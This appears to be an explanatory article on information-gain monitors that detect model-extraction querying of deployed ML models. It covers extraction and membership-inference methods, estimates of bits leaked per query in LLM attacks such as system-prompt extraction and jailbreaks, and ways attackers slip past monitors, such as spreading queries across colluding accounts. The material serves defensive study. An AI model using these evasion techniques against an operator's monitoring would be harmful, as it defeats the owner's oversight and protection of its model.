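# Information gain as a signal for detecting suspicious querying of a machine-learning model

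## What can someone learn about a model by querying it?

Information-gain monitoring is a way to protect a machine-learning model that outsiders can use but not inspect. The operator estimates how much each user could have learned about the model from its answers so far, and raises an alarm when the total grows too large. The idea dates from the late 2010s, when cloud companies had begun selling predictions and security researchers were starting to work out how much those predictions revealed about the models.

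A model, for this purpose, is a function that takes an input, such as a loan applicant's details, and returns a prediction, such as "will repay". Training fits the function to past examples by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Owners often keep the trained model on their own servers and offer a prediction interface, through which a customer's software sends inputs and receives answers, usually for a fee. A query is one input and its answer. The customer sees neither the parameters nor the training data.

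Interfaces differ in how much they return. A classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, has to return at least a label. Many interfaces add confidence scores, one probability for each class, such as "repay 0.87, default 0.13" instead of just "repay". Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that four of the five commercial and open-source services they examined returned such scores. Amazon gave them to 16 significant digits. A language model returns text, and sometimes more than the final reply. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, users normally see summaries of the model's reasoning and its interactions with tools, but the company withholds the full reasoning.

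### Copying the model

In model extraction, an attacker uses queries to build a copy of a model or recover its parameters. Some attackers do this to avoid paying for predictions. Others want to evade a spam or fraud filter, and a copy lets them test inputs in private. A copy can also make attacks on the training data easier.

A copy need not be perfect, so researchers need to measure how closely it matches the original. Tramèr and colleagues counted how often the two models disagreed, first on data resembling the training examples and then on inputs drawn evenly from the whole range of possible inputs. The two rates can differ. For example, a copy of a loan model may agree with the original on ordinary applicants but disagree on improbable ones, such as a 19-year-old with eleven mortgages.

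Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, shows why confidence scores matter so much. The model multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds a constant β, and squeezes the total into a probability:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Anyone who sees the probability can undo the squeezing:

ln( f(x) / (1 − f(x)) ) = w·x + β

The attacker knows both x and f(x), so each query gives a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and β. With d + 1 suitably different queries, the attacker can solve for them all. Across the two-class datasets that Tramèr and colleagues tried, this took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Further queries add no information, because the attacker can already compute every answer.

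The same approach worked on Amazon's live service, where the researchers trained a logistic regression to recognise handwritten digits. The model had 64 features and ten classes, so it had 10 × (64 + 1) = 650 parameters. The attack used 650 queries to produce a copy that matched the original on every input tested. It took 70 seconds and cost seven cents.

Extracting a decision tree requires a different method. A tree sends each input through a series of tests ("is the loan above 5,000?") until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence score. Together, the label and score identify the leaf. The attacker varies one feature at a time and searches for the exact value at which the label or score changes. On BigML, another prediction service, an attack recovered a credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves in under eleven minutes, using 1,150 queries.

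These results come from the services and models of 2016, and the researchers attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts. They also tested the obvious remedy of returning only labels, which increased the number of queries an attack needed but did not prevent it. For two-class linear models, the attacker could train a rough copy, query the points it was least certain about, and retrain. This took 827 queries on average to reach better than 99% agreement with the original. Logistic regressions with more than two classes needed about 26,000 queries on average, about a hundred times as many as with scores. Small neural networks needed 108,200, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that stealing a model with that many queries would be cheaper than paying to use it.

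Larger models are harder to copy exactly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes exact extraction as impossible and even a functionally equivalent copy as computationally prohibitive, though this must be meant as a statement about models in general, since the simple ones above were easy to copy. In practice, attackers settle for a copy that performs about as well. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes attackers who have data resembling the training set from those who have none and must invent inputs, refining them as the answers come back. Attackers usually copy language models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes unauthorised campaigns that ran to millions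 of exchanges.

### Finding out who was in the training data

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as one patient's file, and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. The answer alone can be damaging. If a hospital trained a model only on people with a certain disease, then anyone whose file was in the training data has that disease.

The attack works because models are often more accurate and more confident on examples from their own training data, especially when they are overfitted, meaning that they have learned quirks of the particular examples along with the general pattern. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) presents a general method for exploiting this difference. The attacker first trains "shadow" models that imitate the target, on data the attacker controls. The attacker knows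 which records each shadow model was trained on, and can therefore collect its confidence scores on those records and on others. The attacker then uses these scores, labelled "in" or "out", to train a classifier that tells the two groups apart. Finally, the attacker queries the target with the record of interest and passes the scores to that classifier.

Shokri and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of members and non-members, so that guessing would be right half the time. Their first targets were models trained on 10,000 records each to sort shoppers into 100 purchasing styles. The median share of flagged records that really were members was 94% for a model built with Google's service and 74% for one built with Amazon's default settings. The attack missed very few members. They then tried a Google-built model trained on Texas hospital stays, where membership is sensitive. For half of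 the 100 medical procedures it predicted, more than 70% of the flagged records were true members.

Other models leaked almost nothing. The attack was right 50.3% of the time on a census dataset with two income classes, and 51.7% on handwritten digits. The census model was about as accurate on new records as on its training records, while the shopping model scored 99.9% on its training data and 66% on new data. The number of classes also mattered. When the researchers sorted the same shoppers into two styles instead of 100, the attack's accuracy fell to 50.5%. So how much an answer reveals about membership depends heavily on the model, and the number of queries is a poor measure of it.

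Restricting the output to a label gave partial protection. In tests on neural networks the researchers had trained themselves, it cut the attack's overall accuracy from 92% to 66% on the shopping data and from 83% to 73% on the hospital data. The attack could still exploit differences in how the model mislabelled members and non-members.

The two attacks differ most in how many queries they need. An attacker who has some data like the training data, or basic statistics about it, can build the shadow models without querying the target and then needs only one query per record. An attacker with neither can use the target to generate realistic records, but generating 30,000 synthetic records at an average of 156 queries each takes about 4.7 million queries.

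Large language models have proved harder to attack. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models of up to a billion parameters each to mount one of the strongest known attacks. They scored the attack by the probability that it ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. The score stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions.

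### Entropy, information gain and mutual information

Both kinds of attacker start out uncertain about something and end up less so. Information theory provides a unit for the difference. The entropy of an unknown quantity X is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x, and p(x) is the probability of x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, and eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits.

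Information gain is the fall in entropy once an answer a has arrived:

gain(a) = H(X) − H(X | A = a)

Suppose a membership attacker begins with even odds that a record was in the training data, which is 1 bit of entropy, and becomes 94% sure after one query. The remaining entropy is 0.33 bits, so the information gain is 0.67 bits. The gain from a single query can also be negative. If a second answer contradicts the first and returns the attacker to even odds, entropy rises by 0.67 bits.

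Mutual information removes that awkwardness by averaging over all the answers that might have come back, each weighted by its probability:

I(X; A) = H(X) − Σ p(a) H(X | A = a)

The mutual information between X and the answer A is the expected information gain about X from observing A. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and A are independent.

The same arithmetic applies to sorting data, and this is where most machine-learning students first meet it. Take eight loan records, four repaid and four defaulted. With the classes evenly balanced, the entropy of the class is 1 bit. Now split the records by whether the borrower owns a home, and suppose that the owners comprise three who repaid and one who defaulted, and the non-owners one who repaid and three who defaulted. Each group has the entropy

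−(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4) = 0.811 bits

Each group holds half the records, so the average is also 0.811, and the information gain of the split is 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. A split that completely separated the repaid loans from the others would have gained the full bit. Standard algorithms for growing decision trees compute the information gain of every available split and choose the split with the largest.

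"Information gain" therefore has two senses in the literature on model extraction, and it is not always clear which one a paper uses. In the loan example, it measures how much purer a set of labelled records becomes when a tree splits it. The unknown is the class of a record picked at random from the set. In the other sense, the unknown is the model itself. For example, if a lender approves everyone above a secret income cut-off and an attacker considers eight cut-offs equally likely, the attacker's uncertainty is 3 bits. A query about an applicant in the middle of the range rules out four cut-offs whatever the answer, a gain of 1 bit, and three well-chosen queries identify the cut-off. Calculating this gain doesn't require labelled records, but it does require the attacker's starting beliefs, which are usually hard to specify for a real model.

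The two quantities also differ greatly in scale. Purity gain cannot exceed the entropy of the labels, which is 1 bit for two balanced classes, however complex the model is. Uncertainty about a model is not limited in this way. Determining each of the 650 parameters of the Amazon digit model to ten binary digits, with no prior knowledge of them, would take 6,500 bits. A high purity gain therefore shows that a user's answers are enough to sort the test records well, but not whether the user could reconstruct the model.

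### What a detector needs

To detect suspicious querying, an operator needs a number for each user that rises as the user learns more about the model. In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017) proposed the first such number based on information gain, in the purity sense, and let the model's owner set the threshold for sending a warning.

The choice of threshold depends on what rate of false alarms the operator can tolerate, because paying customers learn from answers too. A low threshold catches a copyist early but also stops a bank that scores thousands of real applicants a day. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives an indication of what companies consider acceptable. It reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, published a false positive rate below 0.1% for its own defences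 against distillation. If that rate applied to accounts, a service with a million honest users could still wrongly flag close to a thousand of them. Detection can also miss attacks. NIST lists detection of suspicious queries among the defences against extraction but warns that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around it.

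## How can the information in a single answer be measured?

Information gain has an exact definition for every query when the unknown is the model itself. Statisticians have used it since the 1950s to decide which experiment to run next, and machine-learning researchers use it to decide which examples are worth paying someone to label. A model's operator can use the same calculation to work out how much a customer should expect to learn about the model from the next answer.

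### The ideal measure

Write θ for the model's parameters, x for the input, y for the answer, and D for all the queries and answers the user has had so far. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, give the expected information gain as

I(θ; y | x, D) = H(θ | D) − E[ H(θ | y, x, D) ]

This is the mutual information between the parameters and the answer, given the user's history. E is the average over the possible answers, weighted by the probabilities the user would assign them.

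Mutual information is symmetric, so the same number also comes out of a calculation about answers:

I(θ; y | x, D) = H(y | x, D) − E[ H(y | x, θ) ]

The first term is now the user's uncertainty about what the answer will be. The second is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even for someone who knew the parameters exactly, which is to say the randomness in the answer itself. Many models have no such randomness and always return the same answer to the same input. The second term is then zero, which leaves

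I(θ; y | x, D) = H(y | x, D)

For a deterministic model, the information in an answer equals the entropy of the user's prediction of that answer. An answer the user could have predicted with certainty reveals nothing, while one of two answers the user considered equally likely reveals one bit. This entropy is also much easier to compute than the entropy of the model's parameters, since a model may have millions of parameters but return a single label.

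The expected total gain from a series of queries is the sum of the expected gains from each query, as long as each gain takes account of every earlier answer. An operator can therefore keep a running total for each user, although D should include any answers the user has seen through other accounts.

### A worked example

If the lender's secret income cut-off had 1,024 equally likely values instead of eight, the attacker's uncertainty would be log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

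A query about an applicant in the middle of the range splits the cut-offs into two groups of 512. Approval and refusal are equally likely, so the answer is worth 1 bit. A query at the very bottom of the range separates one cut-off from the other 1,023, and the attacker can be nearly sure of the answer in advance. Its expected gain is

(1/1,024) × log₂(1,024) + (1,023/1,024) × log₂(1,024/1,023) ≈ 0.011 bits

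An attacker gains no information by repeating a query or by making one whose answer follows from earlier answers. For example, if the lender has approved someone with an income of 40,000, the attacker already knows it will approve someone with 50,000.

An attacker who always queries the middle of the remaining range halves the number of candidates each time and finds the cut-off in ten queries. No strategy can guarantee success with nine, because nine yes-or-no answers can form only 512 patterns. An attacker who tested the cut-offs one by one from the bottom would need about 512 queries on average to gain the same 10 bits. Counting queries would therefore make the second attacker look about fifty times as dangerous as the first.

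The 0.011 bits for the extreme query is an average over two very different outcomes. Once in 1,024 times, the answer identifies the cut-off immediately and gains all 10 bits. Otherwise it gains about 0.0014 bits. An operator who has already seen the answer can record the gain that actually occurred. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, do this for outside auditors, who query a company's model to check whether it treats groups of people differently and might reconstruct the model along the way. They start from a finite list of equally likely candidate models and define "identity leakage" as

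log₂( number of candidates at the start / number still consistent with the answers )

If an audit cuts 1,000 candidates to 20, for example, it has leaked log₂ 50, or about 5.64 bits.

### Why scores can reveal more than labels

An answer cannot carry more bits than the base-2 logarithm of the number of answers the interface could return. A yes-or-no label can carry at most 1 bit, and a label from ten classes at most 3.3 bits. A confidence score rounded to two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits, and the 16 significant digits that Amazon once returned can carry about 53. If the lender in the example reported how far each applicant was above or below the cut-off, one answer would reveal all 10 bits.

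Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, compare the two kinds of interface for linear classifiers. With scores, the attacker needs only the d + 1 queries described earlier, where d is the number of features. With labels alone, the best method they discuss takes roughly 2d·log(1/ε) queries to bring the copy's weights within a distance ε of the true ones. The extra factor is about what one would expect, because specifying each of the d weights to a precision of ε takes around log₂(1/ε) bits, and each label supplies at most one bit.

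Explanations can raise the limit further. Some services explain each prediction by returning its gradient, which lists how much the prediction would change if each feature changed slightly. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, a single gradient can identify the weights of a linear model. For a neural network with d inputs and one layer of h hidden units, the number of gradient queries needed grows as h·log h under certain assumptions about the network, while the number of label queries needed grows at least as fast as d·h.

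The actual information gain from an answer can be far below the maximum number of bits it can carry. For example, a 16-digit score gives no new information to an attacker who has already solved for the model's parameters.

### Approximations for real models

Nobody can list every candidate for a real model or calculate exactly what a user believes about millions of parameters, so operators would have to approximate. Research on active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled, offers several ways to do this.

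The simplest measure is predictive entropy. The operator trains a surrogate model on the user's queries and answers, runs it on the new input, and computes the entropy of its prediction. This entropy approximates H(y | x, D), which is the whole information gain if the model is deterministic. If answers are partly random, it overstates the gain. For example, if a model answered some question by tossing a coin, the predictive entropy would be 1 bit every time the user asked, yet the user would learn nothing about the model's parameters. Houlsby and colleagues note that learners that choose queries by predictive entropy can keep returning to the noisiest inputs for this reason.

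The protected model's own confidence score also cannot replace the surrogate's prediction, because it measures the model's uncertainty about the applicant, not how much the user learns. If the model returns "repay 0.5, default 0.5", the entropy of that pair is 1 bit, but a user who had already copied the model would have predicted the score exactly and gained no information from it.

Houlsby and colleagues subtract the noise, using a method they call Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. In practice, the operator trains several surrogates on the same history and computes

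BALD(x) = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Suppose one surrogate gives an applicant a 90% chance of repaying and another gives 10%. The average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each surrogate's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The score is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both surrogates had predicted 50%, the score would have been zero. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that a high score requires surrogates to make confident but conflicting predictions, which happens when the data so far have several possible explanations.

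The ensemble has to be large and varied enough to represent what the user still doesn't know. With K surrogates, the score for one query cannot exceed log₂ K bits, so an ensemble of eight cannot register more than 3 bits even if the answer contains 50. If the surrogates all make the same mistake, they will agree and the score will be near zero, no matter how much the user would learn from the real answer.

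Fisher information avoids the need for an ensemble. It measures how sharply the probability of an answer changes when the parameters change slightly. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling*, show how to turn it into an estimate of expected information gain, by assuming that the user's beliefs about the parameters follow a bell curve. For a model with one parameter, the estimate is

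gain ≈ ½ log₂(1 + F/P)

where P is the precision of the user's current estimate (one divided by its variance) and F is the Fisher information of the new queries added together. With many parameters, F and P become matrices and the expression becomes ½ log₂ det(F P⁻¹ + Id), where det is the determinant and Id the identity matrix.

The logarithm accounts for overlap between queries. If each query has F equal to the starting P, the first gains 0.5 bits, but ten of them together gain only 1.73 bits, because the later answers mostly repeat information from the earlier ones. Kirsch and Gal also describe a version that needs less computation, which replaces the determinant with a trace, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. It scores each query separately and adds the scores, giving 7.2 bits for the same ten queries. This spares the operator from keeping a large matrix for each user (422,500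 entries for a model with 650 parameters), but it overestimates the information gained by anyone whose queries resemble each other.

Using Fisher information here has two further problems. First, it treats each answer as a random draw from the model's predicted probabilities, whereas many interfaces always return the most likely label. Repeating a query to such an interface reveals nothing, but the formula still assigns it some gain. Second, the bell-curve assumption is least accurate when the user has seen little data and when many parameter settings fit the data equally well, as they usually do in large neural networks. Kirsch and Gal warn that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad and do not quantify the errors.

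Even a perfect estimate of the gain about the parameters might measure the wrong thing. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) objects to BALD because learning about parameters is not the same as learning to make useful predictions. A user could gain many bits about how a loan model treats very rare applicants, such as 19-year-olds with several mortgages, without getting closer to a useful copy of the model. The alternative is to measure the expected gain about the model's answers on a chosen set of realistic inputs. This probably better reflects what most operators want to protect, but it could miss an attacker interested in unusual cases, such as someone trying to evade a fraud filter.

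### Attackers can use the same score

To reduce the number of labels it needs, an active learner picks the query with the highest expected information gain. An attacker who wants to copy a model with few queries has the same goal. Chandrasekaran and colleagues formalized this connection by showing that any active learner that can make up any input, instead of choosing from a pool of real examples, is also a model-extraction attack that needs the same number of queries.

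The number of examples needed to learn a single cut-off to within an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε if the examples are drawn at random, but only as log(1/ε) if the learner chooses them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimated that most of the linear classifiers they tested could be extracted with nine cents' worth of queries at Amazon's prices. When the server gave wrong answers at random with a fixed probability, the cost rose to $3.65. The noise reduced the information in each answer, but the attacker could make up for it by buying more answers.

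Finding the best set of queries is computationally hard in general, but this gives an operator little protection because, as Houlsby and colleagues note, choosing the single most informative query at each step can come close to the best set. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes attacks on linear models that choose inputs to maximise the information each one gives about the parameters.

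The most efficient attackers gain the most information per query, so their totals rise fastest, which helps a monitor. If the operator's measure were exact, an attacker couldn't defeat it by choosing different queries. Finding one of 1,024 cut-offs takes 10 bits whichever queries the attacker chooses, so avoiding high-scoring queries only makes the attack take longer. But if the measure is approximate, an attacker can look for queries that reveal more than the operator's estimate suggests.

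An operator also needs to know what total is dangerous. This is easy to calculate for the cut-off example, but *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) notes that for many kinds of model nobody has worked out how many queries a complete extraction takes.

### The attacker's prior knowledge

Every formula above depends on what the user already believes, and the main difficulty is that the operator has to guess this. The resulting errors can be large even in the simplest case. Suppose an attacker has learned from a former employee that the lender's cut-off is one of the two lowest values. A query at the bottom of the range then gives the attacker 1 bit and reveals the cut-off. An operator who assumes that the attacker considers all 1,024 cut-offs equally likely would record 0.011 bits, about a ninetieth of the true figure. A query in the middle of the range would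 give the same attacker no information, but the operator would record 1 bit.

An attacker's prior knowledge also changes how large a total is dangerous. An attacker who has narrowed the cut-off to 64 adjacent values before the first query has only 6 bits left to learn. If the operator could somehow measure that attacker's information gain correctly, an alarm set at 8 bits would never go off.

Some evidence suggests that this matters a great deal in practice. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) questions reports of attackers copying complex models with only one or two thousand queries. The paper attributes most of that success to data the attackers already had, and notes that researchers in active learning, who face nearly the same problem, report less impressive results. If the paper is right, attackers with good data of their own need the fewest answers and are the hardest to catch by adding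 up what the answers reveal.

Statisticians have tried to make expected information gain less sensitive to wrong starting assumptions. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) takes the lowest gain across a range of starting beliefs close to the assumed one. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) does something similar for cases where the assumed relationship between parameters and observations is wrong, which can make an experiment look more informative than it is. Both methods are designed for an experimenter who is worried about learning too little. A defender worries that someone querying the model will learn too much, and so would need the highest gain among the plausible starting beliefs.

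The right width for that range is not obvious. If the operator allows for every possible belief, almost any yes-or-no query could be worth 1 bit to someone who has narrowed the candidates to two that give different answers. The worst-case total would then amount to a count of distinct queries, which the measure was meant to improve on. So the operator has to assume something about what attackers know. Privacy costs, covered in a later section, avoid this particular assumption by bounding what an answer can depend on.

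### Bits leaked per query in language models

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) make the most direct attempt to relate the information in each answer to the number of queries an attack needs. They tested seven large language models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. In the three kinds of attack they studied, the attacker tried to recover the developer's hidden instructions, to obtain harmful output that the model should refuse, or to recover text that researchers had made the model "unlearn". None of these is model extraction, because the unknown quantity, T, was the hidden text or the success of the attack, not the model's parameters.

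For each setting, Kaneko and Baldwin trained a separate neural network to estimate the mutual information between T and what the attacker could see in a single response. In some runs the attacker saw only the text of the answer, and in others also the model's written reasoning, its logits (the numerical scores behind its choice of each word), or both. They then counted the queries the attacker needed to succeed, up to a limit of 2,000.

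If the number of queries N is inversely proportional to the information per query I, doubling the information halves the number of queries, and a plot of log N against log I has a slope of −1. For attackers who adjusted each query in light of earlier responses, the average slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03. Kaneko and Baldwin call all seven indistinguishable from −1, although the p-value for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.039, slightly below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Its slope of −1.03 is still close enough to −1 for practical purposes. The inverse relationship did not hold for attackers who chose their next query without using the responses, whose slopes were between −0.32 and 0.26.

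Successful attacks took about a thousand queries when only the answer was visible, about a hundred with logits as well, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. Kaneko and Baldwin estimate that showing logits or reasoning leaks about 0.5 extra bits per query. If the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the leakage per query in all these cases, the fall from a thousand queries to a few dozen implies that each answer alone leaked perhaps 0.02 bits.

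This is fairly good evidence that bits per query predict the relative number of queries an attacker needs with different interfaces, at least for attackers who adapt. But the information figures are estimates from a trained network, and the slopes don't show the absolute number of queries needed. Kaneko and Baldwin rely on a theorem for that.

### How many queries must an attacker make?

The theorem concerns an attacker who wants to determine T with a probability of error no greater than ε. If no query reveals more than I bits about T, it gives the minimum number of queries as

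N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

A simple case shows that this can't be right in general. Suppose that T is a single yes-or-no fact, that both possibilities are equally likely, and that one noiseless answer reveals it. Then I is 1 bit, and one query determines T with no error. But the formula gives 6.6 for an error of 1%, which means at least seven queries, and it gives twenty queries for an error of one in a million.

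The mistake is in the use of Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how much uncertainty can remain about a quantity if someone can usually guess it correctly. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, state it for a quantity T with K possible values as

H(T | guess) ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1)

where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The attacker must therefore have gained at least H(T) minus the right-hand side. Kaneko and Baldwin replace the right-hand side with a larger quantity, log₂(1/ε), and conclude that the attacker must have gained at least log₂(1/ε). But the term is subtracted, so making it larger weakens the requirement. The step would justify a minimum of H(T) − log₂(1/ε), which is negative for a one-bit secret whenever ε is below a half.

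The bound that Fano's inequality does support is

N ≥ [ H(T) − h(ε) − ε log₂(K − 1) ] / C

where C is the most information any one answer can carry, whatever the attacker has learned so far. For the one-bit secret with a noiseless answer and an error of 1%, this gives 0.92, so one query. For the 1,024 cut-offs with the same error it gives 9.8, so ten. As ε approaches zero, the numerator approaches H(T), the attacker's initial uncertainty, instead of growing without limit.

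C has to allow for what the attacker has already learned, because that changes how much a query reveals. At the start, asking whether the cut-off is one of the two lowest values gains about 0.02 bits. After nine other answers have narrowed it to the second and third lowest, the same query gains a full bit. Scarlett and Cevher similarly warn about applying the standard results when each query depends on earlier answers. Setting C to 1 is always safe for yes-or-no answers.

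Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a bound for secrets with many possible values, [(1 − ε) log₂ K − 1] / I, assuming that the responses are independent once T is fixed. This bound does follow from Fano's inequality. For hidden instructions, where K is enormous, it also implies their simpler formula unless ε is extremely small. For a secret with two values, such as whether an attack succeeded or failed, the bound is negative and so sets no useful limit.

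Some problems do require a factor of log(1/ε). Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study how many independent observations it takes to decide between two explanations. When the two are equally likely beforehand and each observation is only weak evidence, the number grows in proportion to log(1/ε), because the observer has to average out the noise. For example, if each answer to a yes-or-no question is right 60% of the time, it carries 0.029 bits, and a majority vote over about 130 answers brings the error down to 1%. Even here, Kaneko and Baldwin's formula gives a minimum of 229 answers, which is too high because about 130 are enough. Fano's inequality gives a minimum of 32, which is correct but well below what the majority vote needs.

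Other researchers have begun to reuse the formula. *Spore* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from language models, repeats it as the minimum number of queries for reliable recovery. This error could lead an operator to set too high a query limit. For example, an operator who believed that an attacker needs seven queries to learn a one-bit secret might allow six, even though the first answer could reveal it.

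An attacker may accept an approximate answer, which lowers the minimum again. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of Fano's inequality for this case that divides the number of possible values by the number that are close enough. If someone attacking the lender only needs to be within eight steps of the true cut-off, up to 17 values are close enough, and the information required falls from 10 bits to about log₂(1,024/17) = 5.9 bits. Six queries, each in the middle of the remaining range, leave 16 candidates, and a guess in the middle of those is always within eight steps of the cut-off.

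## How did the first information-gain monitor work?

The monitor designed by Kesarwani and colleagues trains a model on the answers a user has received, tests that model on records from the owner, and reports how close it comes to the owner's model. This spared the researchers from having to guess what an attacker believes. Three of the four worked at IBM's research lab in India and the fourth at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur. They released the design in 2017 and presented a later version in 2018 at ACSAC, a computer security conference.

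The monitor runs at the cloud company that hosts the model and already handles every query and answer. It warns the owner when a user, or a group of users working together, has probably received enough answers to build a good copy. The researchers also suggest that owners could price queries by how much of the model a user has extracted. They concentrated on decision trees, which, unlike logistic regressions, take a varying number of queries to copy, depending on the tree and the method of attack.

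Kesarwani and colleagues knew of no earlier work that estimated how much of a model someone had extracted, although other researchers had already used query histories to stop attacks on decision trees. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) describes a defence that checks for queries close to the boundaries where a tree's decision changes. When it detects an attack, it blocks the user or returns random decisions. In one test, an attacker who sent 40 cover queries for every real one still could not extract the whole tree. But this defence does not keep a running estimate of what each user has learned.

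### Calculating the extraction status

The owner gives the monitor a warning threshold t and a validation set S of records that resemble the training data and whose true classes are known. For a loan model, these could be past applicants who have since repaid or defaulted. Entropy(S) is the entropy of the class of a record picked at random from S.

For each user u, the monitor trains a decision tree T_u on all the user's queries and answers so far. This tree is the surrogate model. The monitor then runs every validation record through T_u and notes which leaf it reaches. The leaves divide S into groups, and the information gain of the tree is

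IG(S, T_u) = Entropy(S) − Σ (|S_l| / |S|) × Entropy(S_l)

where S_l is the group of records that reach leaf l, |S_l| is their number, and the sum runs over all the leaves. This is the same calculation as in the home-ownership example, except that a whole tree divides the records instead of a single split. The monitor uses the records' true classes to compute the entropy of each leaf.

Finally, the monitor calculates the information gain of the owner's tree, T_O, on the same records and divides:

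Extraction status of u = 100 × IG(S, T_u) / IG(S, T_O)

The monitor warns the owner about every user whose status exceeds the threshold t. The owner can have it repeat the calculation at fixed intervals or after a certain number of queries.

Suppose the validation set contains 100 loans, of which 50 were repaid and 50 defaulted, so its entropy is 1 bit. The owner's tree has two leaves, one with 45 repaid loans and 5 defaults, and the other with 5 repaid loans and 45 defaults. Each leaf has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the tree's information gain is 0.531 bits. A tree trained on the answers a user received separates the same loans less cleanly, with 35 repaid loans and 15 defaults in one leaf, and 15 repaid loans and 35 defaults in the other. Each of its leaves has an entropy of 0.881 bits, so its gain is 0.119 bits. The user's extraction status is 0.119 / 0.531, or 22%.

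The status is not proportional to accuracy. In this example, the owner's tree classifies 90 loans correctly and the user's tree 70, while guessing would get 50 right. The user's tree has half of the owner's advantage over guessing but a status of only 22%. If it classified 80 loans correctly, with the errors evenly divided between the two leaves, its status would be 52%. An owner who set the threshold at 50% would get no warning until the user's tree was about 79% accurate, compared with 90% for the owner's. Kesarwani and colleagues don't recommend a threshold.

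The calculation also ignores the attacker's prior knowledge, so the monitor would underestimate a rival bank that had its own loan records.

The validation set has to be good enough to reveal what the user knows. In the extreme case where every loan in it was repaid, its entropy is zero, both trees have a gain of zero, and the status is undefined. Kesarwani and colleagues therefore recommend that the owner score the validation set before handing it over:

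Score(S) = IG(Tr, tree trained on S) / Entropy(Tr)

Here Tr is the confidential training set. The owner trains a tree on the validation records alone and measures how well it divides the training records by class. A score near 1 means the validation records contain most of the pattern in the training data, while a low score means the owner should trust the monitor's percentages less.

### Searching for colluding accounts

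An attacker can divide the queries among several accounts so that no single account reaches the threshold. Kesarwani and colleagues therefore wanted the monitor to find the k accounts, out of n, whose combined queries reveal the most about the model.

The exhaustive method tries every possible group of k accounts. For each group, the monitor pools the queries and answers, trains a tree on them, and computes the tree's information gain. It then reports the group with the highest gain and that group's extraction status. For groups of five, the monitor must train 252 trees if there are ten accounts and about 8 trillion if there are a thousand.

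The greedy method builds the group one account at a time. It starts with the account whose tree has the highest gain, then tries adding each of the others in turn and keeps the one that produces the best tree from the pooled answers. It repeats this step until the group has k accounts. To find a group of five, it trains 40 trees when there are ten accounts to choose from and 4,990 when there are a thousand.

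The greedy method can miss accounts that are useful only in combination. Suppose a lender approves every applicant who earns more than 40,000 and refuses everyone else. Account A queries the model only about people above the cut-off, and account B only about people below it. Each account receives only one kind of answer, so the monitor's tree for it has a single leaf and a gain of zero. Together, their answers could locate the cut-off quite precisely. The exhaustive method would find this pair, but the greedy algorithm, as Kesarwani and colleagues wrote it, adds an account only if the resulting tree has a gain above zero. If A and B were the only accounts, it would select neither and report a status of 0%. Starting from the best pair instead of the best single account would solve this case but require training about half a million trees for a thousand accounts.

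Both methods identify the accounts whose pooled answers would reveal the most about the model. They can't show that the accounts are working together, and honest customers' pooled answers may also produce a high status.

### Measuring how much of the input space a user has covered

The information-gain strategy requires the monitor to store every query and keep retraining trees, which takes a lot of storage and computation when there are many users. Kesarwani and colleagues also propose a less demanding strategy, which trains no trees and records how much of the space of possible inputs each user has explored.

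Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box in the feature space. In a loan model with two features, for example, a leaf might cover everyone aged 20 to 70 with an income between 40,000 and 100,000. If two applicants reach the same leaf, everyone whose age and income lie between theirs must reach it too. BigML's answers included an identifier for the leaf as well as the label, so a user could tell when two queries had reached the same leaf.

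For each user and each leaf of the owner's tree, the monitor stores the lowest and highest value of every feature among the queries that reached the leaf. These values define a smaller box inside the leaf, and its volume is the product of its widths:

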